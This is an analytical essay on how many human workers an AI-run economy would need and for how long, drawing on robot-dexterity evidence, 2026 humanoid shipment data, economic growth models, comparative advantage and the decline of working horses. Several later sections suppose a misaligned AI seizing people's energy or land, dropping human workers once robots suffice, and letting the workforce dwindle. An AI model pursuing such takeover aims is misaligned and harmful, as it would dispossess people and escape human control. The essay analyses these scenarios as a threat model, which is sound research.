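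A robot can avoid such repairs by pulling out an entire failed module and pushing in a spare, so that the delicate work happens on a well-lit bench or not at all. Airlines and data centres already replace whole modules in this way. At a Shanghai trade fair in September 2026, robots inserted optical modules for data centres and plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). A factory in the city already uses the memory-card system. This is good evidence about the AI supply chain because servers are among the things an AI would most want to keep running. But server makers design these parts for quick replacement, so it is weaker evidence that robots could replace a corroded pump in a refinery.

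Builders can also avoid fiddly installation by assembling and testing a whole electrical room in a factory, then delivering it in one piece. Engineers who design for robots from the start can leave room for a gripper, lay cables in open channels, and use guide pins and connectors that join when pushed together, as they do for equipment on the seabed.

These methods mostly help with new equipment. In existing plants, an AI's robots would face awkward openings like those at Fukushima. The AI could keep people for repairs there, or scrap the old equipment early and replace it. According to the task analysis, if everything had to be automated today, machines would be unable to do a few per cent of tasks and could do a larger share only awkwardly. Those figures are guesses about robots, whereas the shares in the table come from employment data.

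### How much a robot needs to feel

The case for a longer human role in such work depends heavily on touch. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) criticises companies such as Tesla and Figure, an American humanoid maker, for trying to teach robots from videos of people using their hands. The companies hope to repeat the success of AI systems that learned to handle speech, images and text from huge amounts of data. Brooks argues that those systems all depended on earlier work to capture and prepare the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object has begun to slip.

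Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much dexterity depends on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she takes about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling to turn it round. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

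However, the woman with numb fingers did light the match, even though she had hardly any time to adapt. People with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by sight. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. These people make up for a crude hand with intelligence and patience, and an AI that could do all the thinking would have plenty of both.

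A reader raised a similar objection with Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was still well below what factory jobs require. He said many factory workers constantly do things like reach into a bag they can't see into, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one, which nobody can do without touch. He added that people with no arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs.

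Binder is talking about restructuring the jobs. Brooks disputes a narrower claim, that humanoids will take over human jobs as they are and do them just as well. He expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years, many of them on wheels, with grippers or suction cups for hands. His argument is therefore weak if an AI rebuilds its workplaces. It is stronger for reaching into unseen parts of old equipment, which is also among the hardest work in the task analysis.

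Some of Brooks's evidence is already out of date. He pointed to fifteen challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had set for humanoids, all easy for an eight-year-old, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder ones. Figure has also added cameras to its robot's palms and touch sensors to its fingertips, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, so the robot no longer depends on sight alone. But Figure collects its examples of people doing tasks through a phone app and wearable cameras, as the Russian commentator Леви explains in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* (2026), and these don't record what a person's fingers feel.

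Brooks doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, and elsewhere predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. That is a reasonable estimate for research by people, but an AI that could do all the thinking might design a better hand much sooner. It would still have to run the hand for thousands of hours to find out whether the fingers lasted.

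### Humanoid robots at work in late 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the Chinese company AgiBot alone shipped 9,700, though people in the industry told the newspaper that mass production is not yet commercial success.

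The robots' working records are less impressive. ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 humanoids to load and unload parts. According to City News Service, they handled about 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98 per cent. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, so one person could do the whole year's work in about 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. At a 2 per cent failure rate, a robot would fail about twice an hour, and somebody may have to sort out those failures. When the robots first arrived, they needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and oil stains and changes in the light continued to cause trouble.

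BMW tested a humanoid from Figure at its plant in South Carolina for about ten months in 2025. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* (2026) reports that it did the same operation throughout, in an area prepared for it, while the people nearby switched between tasks and dealt with problems. Humanoids tend to slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. This supports Cotra's diagnosis, since coping with a change is mainly a matter of control. But the same report lists cooling and battery life as unsolved, and a robot with a flat battery can't work, however capable its AI is.

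Figure announced its most ambitious test in September 2026. It said robots running its new control model, Helix 2.5, had worked in 30 homes that were not in the model's training data. The robots had to pick up 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), an attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole task and no one had to intervene for safety, but the robot could take as long as three minutes to fold each towel. In one video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

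The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's videos of people completed about 9 per cent. These are the company's own results, which no independent researchers have reviewed, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) points out. Even so, the difference suggests that better training can greatly improve what the same body can do. A few weeks earlier, Brooks had complained that the "homes" in such demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Real living rooms are a better test, though clearing one is easier than getting around a whole house with stairs.

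A score of 56 per cent may also understate how well the robots handle single objects. A robot that picked up each of 14 toys correctly 96 per cent of the time would clear the whole room only 56 per cent of the time. Small error rates compound in the same way in a long repair, where one dropped bolt can undo an hour's work.

Companies are still cautious about ordering humanoid robots. The logistics firm GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids from the American maker Apptronik into its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

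### Wear, repair and the last 1 per cent

To replace a human worker, a robot would have to be durable as well as capable. Lee compares the human body, which heals and can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A robot isn't worth having if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Six years before the conversation, Lee wrote that small delivery robots, which are simpler machines, seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and repair costs are part of the reason.

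How soon a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its speed and working hours. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night at a person's speed would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it worked as few hours as BMW's robot did, it would take eight months, and at the speed of the ZhaoFeng robots well over a year and a half, not counting repairs.

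The task analysis treats frequent breakdowns as a real barrier, but one that ordinary engineering can overcome. Manufacturers already make sealed arms for foundries, and today's humanoids are light because their makers want them to be safe in homes. This is reasonable for arms bolted to a floor, which can also draw power from a cable. It is less convincing for jointed fingers, or for a machine that must carry its own battery up a telephone pole. Breakdowns also create repair work, which is among the hardest work to automate, so if robots can't repair one another, adding robots creates more jobs for people.

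Lee concedes that hands matter less than reliability. He thinks very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs, but he doubts they would do all of them. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person kept on to carry parts to the robot, unload the self-driving truck or fix whatever breaks. Companies would then expand these operations, adding people as well as machines.

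Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, already pays casual workers to shut doors that passengers have left open, according to Brooks. The cars can't close their own doors, but adding a motor would end that job. Many of Lee's examples, such as connecting fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces, are harder to design away.

Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not hold industry back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. With Lee's figure of 1 per cent, it could grow a hundredfold. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then. But his reply relies on people being there to do those tasks, so it supports the labour argument until the tasks are automated.

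It also doesn't fully answer Lee's point about place. The tasks are scattered across the world, and a released office worker in Ohio can't help at a mine in Chile until someone moves him. An AI could send crews from site to site, as mining companies already do, and save routine jobs for their visits, but equipment could still break down between visits.

The person at the mine might not need much skill. Lee thinks that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. *The industrial explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes AI-directed human labour as the first phase of rapid industrial growth, before robots take over the physical work. Almost any healthy adult with working hands could then do the job at the mine without being a trained electrician,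 so the AI would have little reason to keep any particular person.

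## How many people would an AI economy need, and for how long?

Even if an AI could replace any particular miner or electrician with another healthy adult, somebody would still have to do the job. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track how the number changes. In her conversation with Lee, she guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and he accepts the figure. They disagree about how far the number could fall and how soon it could reach zero.

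### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036, and that it could happen within five years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra's forecast relies on companies automating physical work and software at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent overall. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry's use of AI by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary skills. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the industry likes new technology and faces few of the rules that protect consumers. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over the work.

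Lee reasons from how slowly working machines have spread in the past. Ten years ago, Waymo's software already handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Once somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable and durable as a person, he would allow another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

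Neither forecast comes from a model, and both depend heavily on which past technology seems most similar. Driverless taxis share the road with strangers and need approval from regulators, whereas a chip maker can rearrange its own factory floor. Lee's comparison therefore probably overstates the delay inside factories. It is a better guide to power lines, roads and old mines, where a robot has to work with the site as it is.

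Cotra's timetable is also short. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. If most of the physical work came afterwards, AI would have about five years to learn it and get enough machines built.

### A thousand people with earpieces

Cotra asks Lee about a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand people sustain a population of AIs by doing unskilled physical work that the AIs direct through cameras and earpieces.

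Lee accepts that an AI could run a society this way, though he hopes people would refuse to live like that. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand workers were enough, he argues, the AI could use humanoid robots instead and keep repairing or replacing them, even if they broke down every week.

Cotra's scenario also includes millions of robots. The thousand or few thousand people would do the remaining odd jobs, like the workers in highly automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee still thinks the number is far too low, because the odd jobs are in so many different places. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee doesn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

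Suppose the AI supply chain needs 50 million workers today, one reading of "tens of millions". If machines took over 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent would occupy 500,000 people. If the economy then grew tenfold and the same share of the work still needed people, it would occupy 5 million.

| Share of the work that still needs people | People needed at today's output | People needed at ten times the output |
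|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 1% | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.002% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

To need only a thousand people, an AI would have to automate all but one part in 50,000 of the work. That is much harder than reaching the 95 to 99 per cent that Lee expects of machines in many jobs. The number of people needed would also rise again as the economy grew, although by less than the table suggests if the AI built bigger mines rather than more of them.

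The table probably understates the effect of distance. A remote mine may need someone on hand day and night, even if there is only an hour's work in each shift. Covering that post takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. An AI that didn't care how tired they were could manage with two, each on duty for 84 hours a week, but two people at every remote site would still be far more than the work itself requires.

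The headcount also depends on what the economy has to produce. Lee is thinking of a modern civilisation with its full range of products, but a misaligned AI could let many industries close, and a few human owners would need only some of them. Neither Cotra nor Lee says whether the totals include the people who would grow food for the workers.

### Know-how in the chip factories

The earpiece is useful only if the AI knows what to tell the worker. Lee doubts that the AI would know this in a chip factory, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and find hard to write down. He and Cotra disagree about whether anyone would have a strong enough reason to teach that knowledge to an AI.

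Lee suggests that a chip maker that replaced its workers would save the wages of a few thousand people, but its factory might not run much faster. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there largely to deal with occasional breakdowns.

Cotra thinks the profit would come from having more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, and she expects the shortage to get worse. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra, points out that American efforts to make more chips at home are short of trained workers. An AI that had learned the work could help staff a new factory anywhere.

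Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But he suspects that the hard part is passing on the Taiwanese experts' knowledge, in which case automating the physical work would not help much.

If he is right, even a few thousand specialists would be very hard to replace. An AI with millions of willing workers but no specialists might spend years relearning how to make its chips.

However, his thought experiment of a world that suddenly loses all its chip workers makes the problem look more permanent than it is, because an AI company could study these people for years while they were still at work. With the cameras and earpieces, each repair would leave a record of what the worker saw, what the AI suggested and whether it worked. The record would not include what the worker felt by touch, but it would contain a lot of what now exists only in people's memories. AI-directed human labour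 would therefore make the specialists easier to replace, even while it kept other people in work.

### More manual workers before fewer

Demand for manual workers could rise before it falls. In a May 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide rapid industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, an AI watches through workers' phones, advises each of them in real time, improves how the factory runs and coordinates large projects. This stage requires hardly any new machinery.

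Robots and other actuators then gradually replace people, until a network of automated factories can make all of its own machines. In the last stage, this network is replaced by nanotechnology, here meaning microscopic machines that can build a wide range of structures.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because AI brings average workers close to the level of the best ones.
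- Better organisation triples output, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs have gone move into physical work.

Together these come to twelve, which they round down to ten.

This looks too optimistic. The first two gains probably overlap, since good firms tend to attract good workers. Binder's technical work on automated growth also uses a much smaller gap between firms. In that work, a factory near the top of its industry gets roughly 50 per cent more output than the average one from the same inputs, and only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could plausibly improve. The two comparisons may not measure exactly the same thing, but if better organisation raised output by a fifth instead of tripling it, the total gain would be about fivefold.

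More productive workers would also need more ore, electricity and machinery. An AI can tell a crew how to lay bricks faster, for example, but the crew can't lay more bricks than it is supplied with. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and say they have less confidence in it than usual.

Higher productivity could also reduce the number of people an AI needs. If each worker produced six times as much, as the first two gains imply, a little over 8 million people could do what 50 million do now. An AI that only wanted to keep its existing chips and power plants running could then need far fewer workers. Demand for workers would rise only if output grew faster than productivity.

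Binder expects that AGI would set off a rush to build robots, chips and automated factories. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and idle factories would start up again. He thinks more people might work in factories for as long as the boom lasted.

The workers in this boom would be helping to build their replacements, though few of them would have to work on the robots directly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require floor space equal to about twenty of Tesla's Texas factories, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. These figures leave out the miners and the companies that make the parts. Even so, a workforce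 of this size could assemble enough robots in a few years to replace tens of millions of people, if the robots were good enough.

### How quickly machines could copy themselves

How long the boom lasted would depend on how fast machines could produce more machines. Binder's estimates come from a series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, based on the same kind of input-output tables as the task analysis of manual work. The series begins with an economy in which robots and AI already do every job, using American production methods from 2017. For each industry, it balances

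output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

where *g* is the growth rate. The highest *g* at which all the industries balance at once is the fastest that the whole economy can grow, a result that Binder takes from the mathematician John von Neumann.

For example, suppose equipment worth $100 can produce $60 of additional equipment a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and wear. Then *g* is 0.6. If the new equipment goes straight to work, the total doubles in 0.69 divided by *g* years, or about 14 months.

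The real tables give a similar answer. Allowing for poorer ores, cleaner energy and the time it takes to build things, *g* is 0.59 if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, which would double the economy in about fourteen months. If factories never stop, *g* is 0.95 and the economy would double in about nine months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and factories kept their present hours, doubling would take a little over two years.

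Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are useless without workers. Full automation would remove the need for workers, but somebody would still decide how much to consume. A misaligned AI could reinvest nearly everything, while owners who wanted a lot of goods for themselves or other people would have to accept slower growth. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

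The third part of the series allows production methods to change, but only to ones that people already use or have used in the past. Mines without people don't need offices, lunches or driver's cabs. When an economy doubles every year, building machines to last thirty years makes little sense, so cheaper, less durable equipment becomes attractive. Very cheap robot labour would also make some older methods worth using again, such as those of 1947, when factories used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel. With these changes, *g* rises to between 1 and 2, a doubling every four to eight months. Binder is fairly sure about the savings from not having to provide for people, but much less certain about the savings on equipment and from older methods.

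While robots were scarce and AI-directed people were plentiful, an AI in a hurry might build simple, old-style steel mills that needed many workers instead of waiting for advanced machinery. This could also raise demand for people at first.

All of these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from the present American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. It works out how much to invest in each industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment. Even if all the surplus goes into growth, energy production can't double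 in the first two years. With realistic construction delays, it takes about four years to double, and the next doubling takes roughly two more.

In the same calculation, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. A robot that worked day and night at a person's speed would do the work of four full-time workers, so 20 million robots could in principle replace 80 million people. This is more than the 50 million in the earlier example, which suggests that an AI would still need people for about four years after robots could do every task. It would need them for longer if most of the robots were building new factories, or if they worked as slowly as the ones at the ZhaoFeng bearing factory.

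Lee could accept all of this and still expect self-sufficiency to take fifty years, because the four-year build-up begins only when robots can do everything, and input-output tables can't be used to predict when that will happen. The calculation is more of a problem for Cotra, because self-sufficiency by 2036 would require capable robots by about 2032, unless companies had already built much of the new industry by then.

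### From 20,000 robots to 100 million

Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times. That puts the world total at about 18,000, so 20,000 is a reasonable starting point. Reaching 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures, would take a 5,000-fold increase, or slightly more than twelve doublings (twelve give a 4,096-fold increase).

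The starting number of robots is disputed. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Part of the disagreement may be over whether a robot on wheels counts as a humanoid. But the choice of starting number hardly affects the long-run estimate, because starting with twice as many robots saves only one doubling.

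The speed of doubling is far more important:

| Time to double | Where the figure comes from | Time for twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 months | Binder's series, with improved production methods | 4 to 8 years |
| 6 months | Growth in humanoid production, 2022 to 2025, from Denain and Rivière | 6 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's main estimate for robots that build robots | 12 years |
| 16 months | Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030 | 16 years |
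| 6 years | The latest doubling of robots of all kinds, from Forethought | 72 years |

Forethought's figure of one year comes from two rough calculations. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling in two years, or less if AI runs the factories better. The second calculation assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It could then pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories quickly as well would make the doubling slower. The note's main text gives about a year, while its appendix ends by suggesting a few years.

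Humanoid production has recently grown faster than this, but Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the trend. Doubling production is easy when it starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or publicity. Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), still show this pattern. A third of the robots went into entertainment and another 27 per cent into research and data collection. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and logistics 4.9 per cent, so fewer than 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses.

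Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, though "commercial" may include robots that greet visitors. More recent figures also suggest that robots are being used as greeters. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that shipments of humanoid robots passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still trying the robots out, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

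Such a rapid rise in numbers counts against Lee by his own test. But he also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs, and a robot's ability to greet theme park visitors is weak evidence that it could keep a copper mine running.

Supply would limit growth too. The tightest constraint Denain and Rivière found is on reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement at a joint. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

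Denain and Rivière consider a sudden surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the factories and leave out most of the work robots could do in building other robots, so an AI-run industry might make more.

How long people are needed also depends on how long the robots last. At 10 million a year, it would take ten years to build 100 million robots if none wore out. If each lasted five years, there would never be more than 50 million at once unless production kept growing. So if Lee is right to worry about repairs, people could be needed for years longer, even after factories had learned to make robots in huge numbers.

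But an AI wouldn't need to replace every group of workers at the same time. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, graphics processing units, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, last about five to seven years. An AI with plenty of these chips could go without new ones for a while, but it couldn't wait that long for someone to fix a broken electrical transformer. It would need electricians more urgently than chip makers, even though chip makers are harder to train.

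### Machines the size of bacteria

All these estimates are for fairly ordinary machines made in factories. Cotra thinks AI might instead become self-sufficient through microscopic machines that copy themselves. In her conversation with Lee, she imagines a superintelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory experiments until they produce something small, partly biological and able to reproduce. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that such machines might resemble bacteria, use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and copy themselves within hours. Eventually the AI might run inside them.

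If this worked, the need for human labour could end while humanoid robots were still bad at repairing pumps. The AI might first need some laboratory workers, but it would not need to build 100 million robots.

Forethought estimates how fast such machines could multiply by comparing them with living things. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria may be too simple to be a guide to a whole economy, so Davidson and Hadshar think the shortest doubling time is likely to be days or weeks. At one doubling a week, twelve doublings would take about three months.

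The idea that tiny self-copying machines could build industrial infrastructure is much more speculative than anything in the input-output tables. Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves from simple materials, but not that they can build a chip factory or a power line, and nobody has made a machine that comes close to doing so.

Forethought also extrapolates the way costs fall in ordinary industries across a billionfold increase in the number of robots. Depending on how quickly costs fall, this gives a doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the others.

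Lee allows that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do without human workers, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem with flight. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that it is hard to be confident that the chance of a faster solution is very low, because nobody knows how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any person could invent new technology. If the solution did come quickly, the number of humanoid robots would give little warning that people would soon no longer be needed.

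## Would it pay to keep people working once machines could do every task?

If factories had made enough capable robots to do every job in the AI supply chain, an AI could manage without people, but it might still get more done with them. Cotra's last stage, supremacy, begins only when output would rise if people left, and until then each worker adds something. Keeping workers makes sense if what they add is worth more than the food, land and attention they use.

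### Comparative advantage

The theory of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect people to keep working alongside machines that are better at everything. The English economist David Ricardo used it in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than any other producer would, even if it is worse at making everything.

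An online post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives a hypothetical example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far more efficient at both. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, both save energy. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

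The same reasoning applies to jobs. Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies how technology changes work, imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because an hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's pay, while slower knitters give up much less. Susskind argues that leaving people idle would be wasteful even if machines outdid them at every task. Machines would concentrate on the tasks where their lead was largest, and people could do some of the others.

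This argument is sound under certain assumptions. The hamburger example takes the existence of the person and the AI as given and ignores the resources needed to sustain them. It also assumes that each keeps its own energy and could refuse the trade and live on what it makes alone. Finally, it assumes that the amount of AI is fixed. Messi can't copy himself to do the knitting, but an AI that wanted more videos could build more chips and run another copy of itself. Ricardo's conclusion may not hold for people if an AI can take what they own, stop feeding them or replace them.

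### Land and sunlight

The AI could make 500 cat videos with the energy the person spends on one. It saves 10 joules by trading for the video, but would gain 10,000 by taking the person's energy. The post concludes that trade gives people no extra security unless something else already stops the AI from robbing them.

According to the post, if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only that day, the AI would attempt the robbery even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That chance looks too low. A day's trading would save the AI 1,000 joules and a successful robbery would bring in a million, so the chance would have to be better than one in a thousand, even if the AI lost only the trade by failing. A threshold of one in a thousand would still give the person little protection.

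An AI that could do every job with its own machines would lose much less by driving people away than a rich country would by invading a much weaker one, so the fact that rich countries trade with weaker ones instead of invading them may not count against this argument. According to the post, most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild, and hardly any country is better than another at everything.

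In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, applied similar reasoning to sunlight in response to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the light if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that didn't care about people would not leave the gap for Earth either.

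Offering to work for the AI would help only if people could produce more with the same sunlight than the AI could, by the AI's standards. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He adds that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

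How soon an AI would want people's land would depend on how fast it grew. An AI that had just built its first robots could cover plenty of desert with solar panels before it needed farmland. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, roughly thirteen doublings more. If energy output kept doubling every two years after the slow start in Binder's model, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in under thirty years, and the AI would be competing with farmers well before that. It might put much of its equipment in space, as Stock expects, but Yudkowsky argues that it would still have no reason to leave Earth's share of the sunlight alone.

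Yudkowsky says human bodies need 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, which is only about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. But crops usually turn less than 1 per cent of the light that falls on them into food, so farms take up a much larger share of Earth's surface than that. A misaligned AI could feed a few million workers from a small part of today's farmland, and might prefer to use the rest for something else.

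If a few people owned the economy and everyone else kept their farms, those farmers could feed themselves and trade with one another even if no owner wanted to hire them. But their protection would come from their land, whether or not their labour was useful to anyone.

### What happened to working horses

Yudkowsky also compares people to horses. He says horses could be sent to the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work is not always worth the cost of its hay. Tim H. (2025), in *learning more from horse employment history*, shows how this can happen even when the horse has a comparative advantage.

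In his example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should let the horse do one of them, because this frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. But if the profit on those ten ton-miles is less than the cost of feeding the horse, the farmer is better off getting rid of it.

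By 1900, predictions that machines would make horses obsolete had been failing for decades. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left in 1833, after the railway opened. But railways brought so many goods and passengers to their stations that, according to Tim H., the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

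The motor vehicle was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, 13.9 million in 1940 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88 per cent in 45 years (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). In England, 3.25 million horses were working in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. He says that all these horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed" (reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

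These figures support Yudkowsky's claim about the value of the horses' work, but slaughter accounted for only part of the decline in their numbers. According to figures in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 11.4 million from 1940 to 1958, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million, mostly for dog and cat food. The number killed at these plants equalled 6% of that year's decline in 1940 and 49% in 1956.

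Many of the other horses probably died of old age or went to uninspected slaughterhouses, and farmers bred too few to replace them. Only about half as many foals were reportedly born in 1924 as in 1918. An AI or a group of owners could likewise let a human workforce shrink without killing anyone, by no longer providing for new workers.

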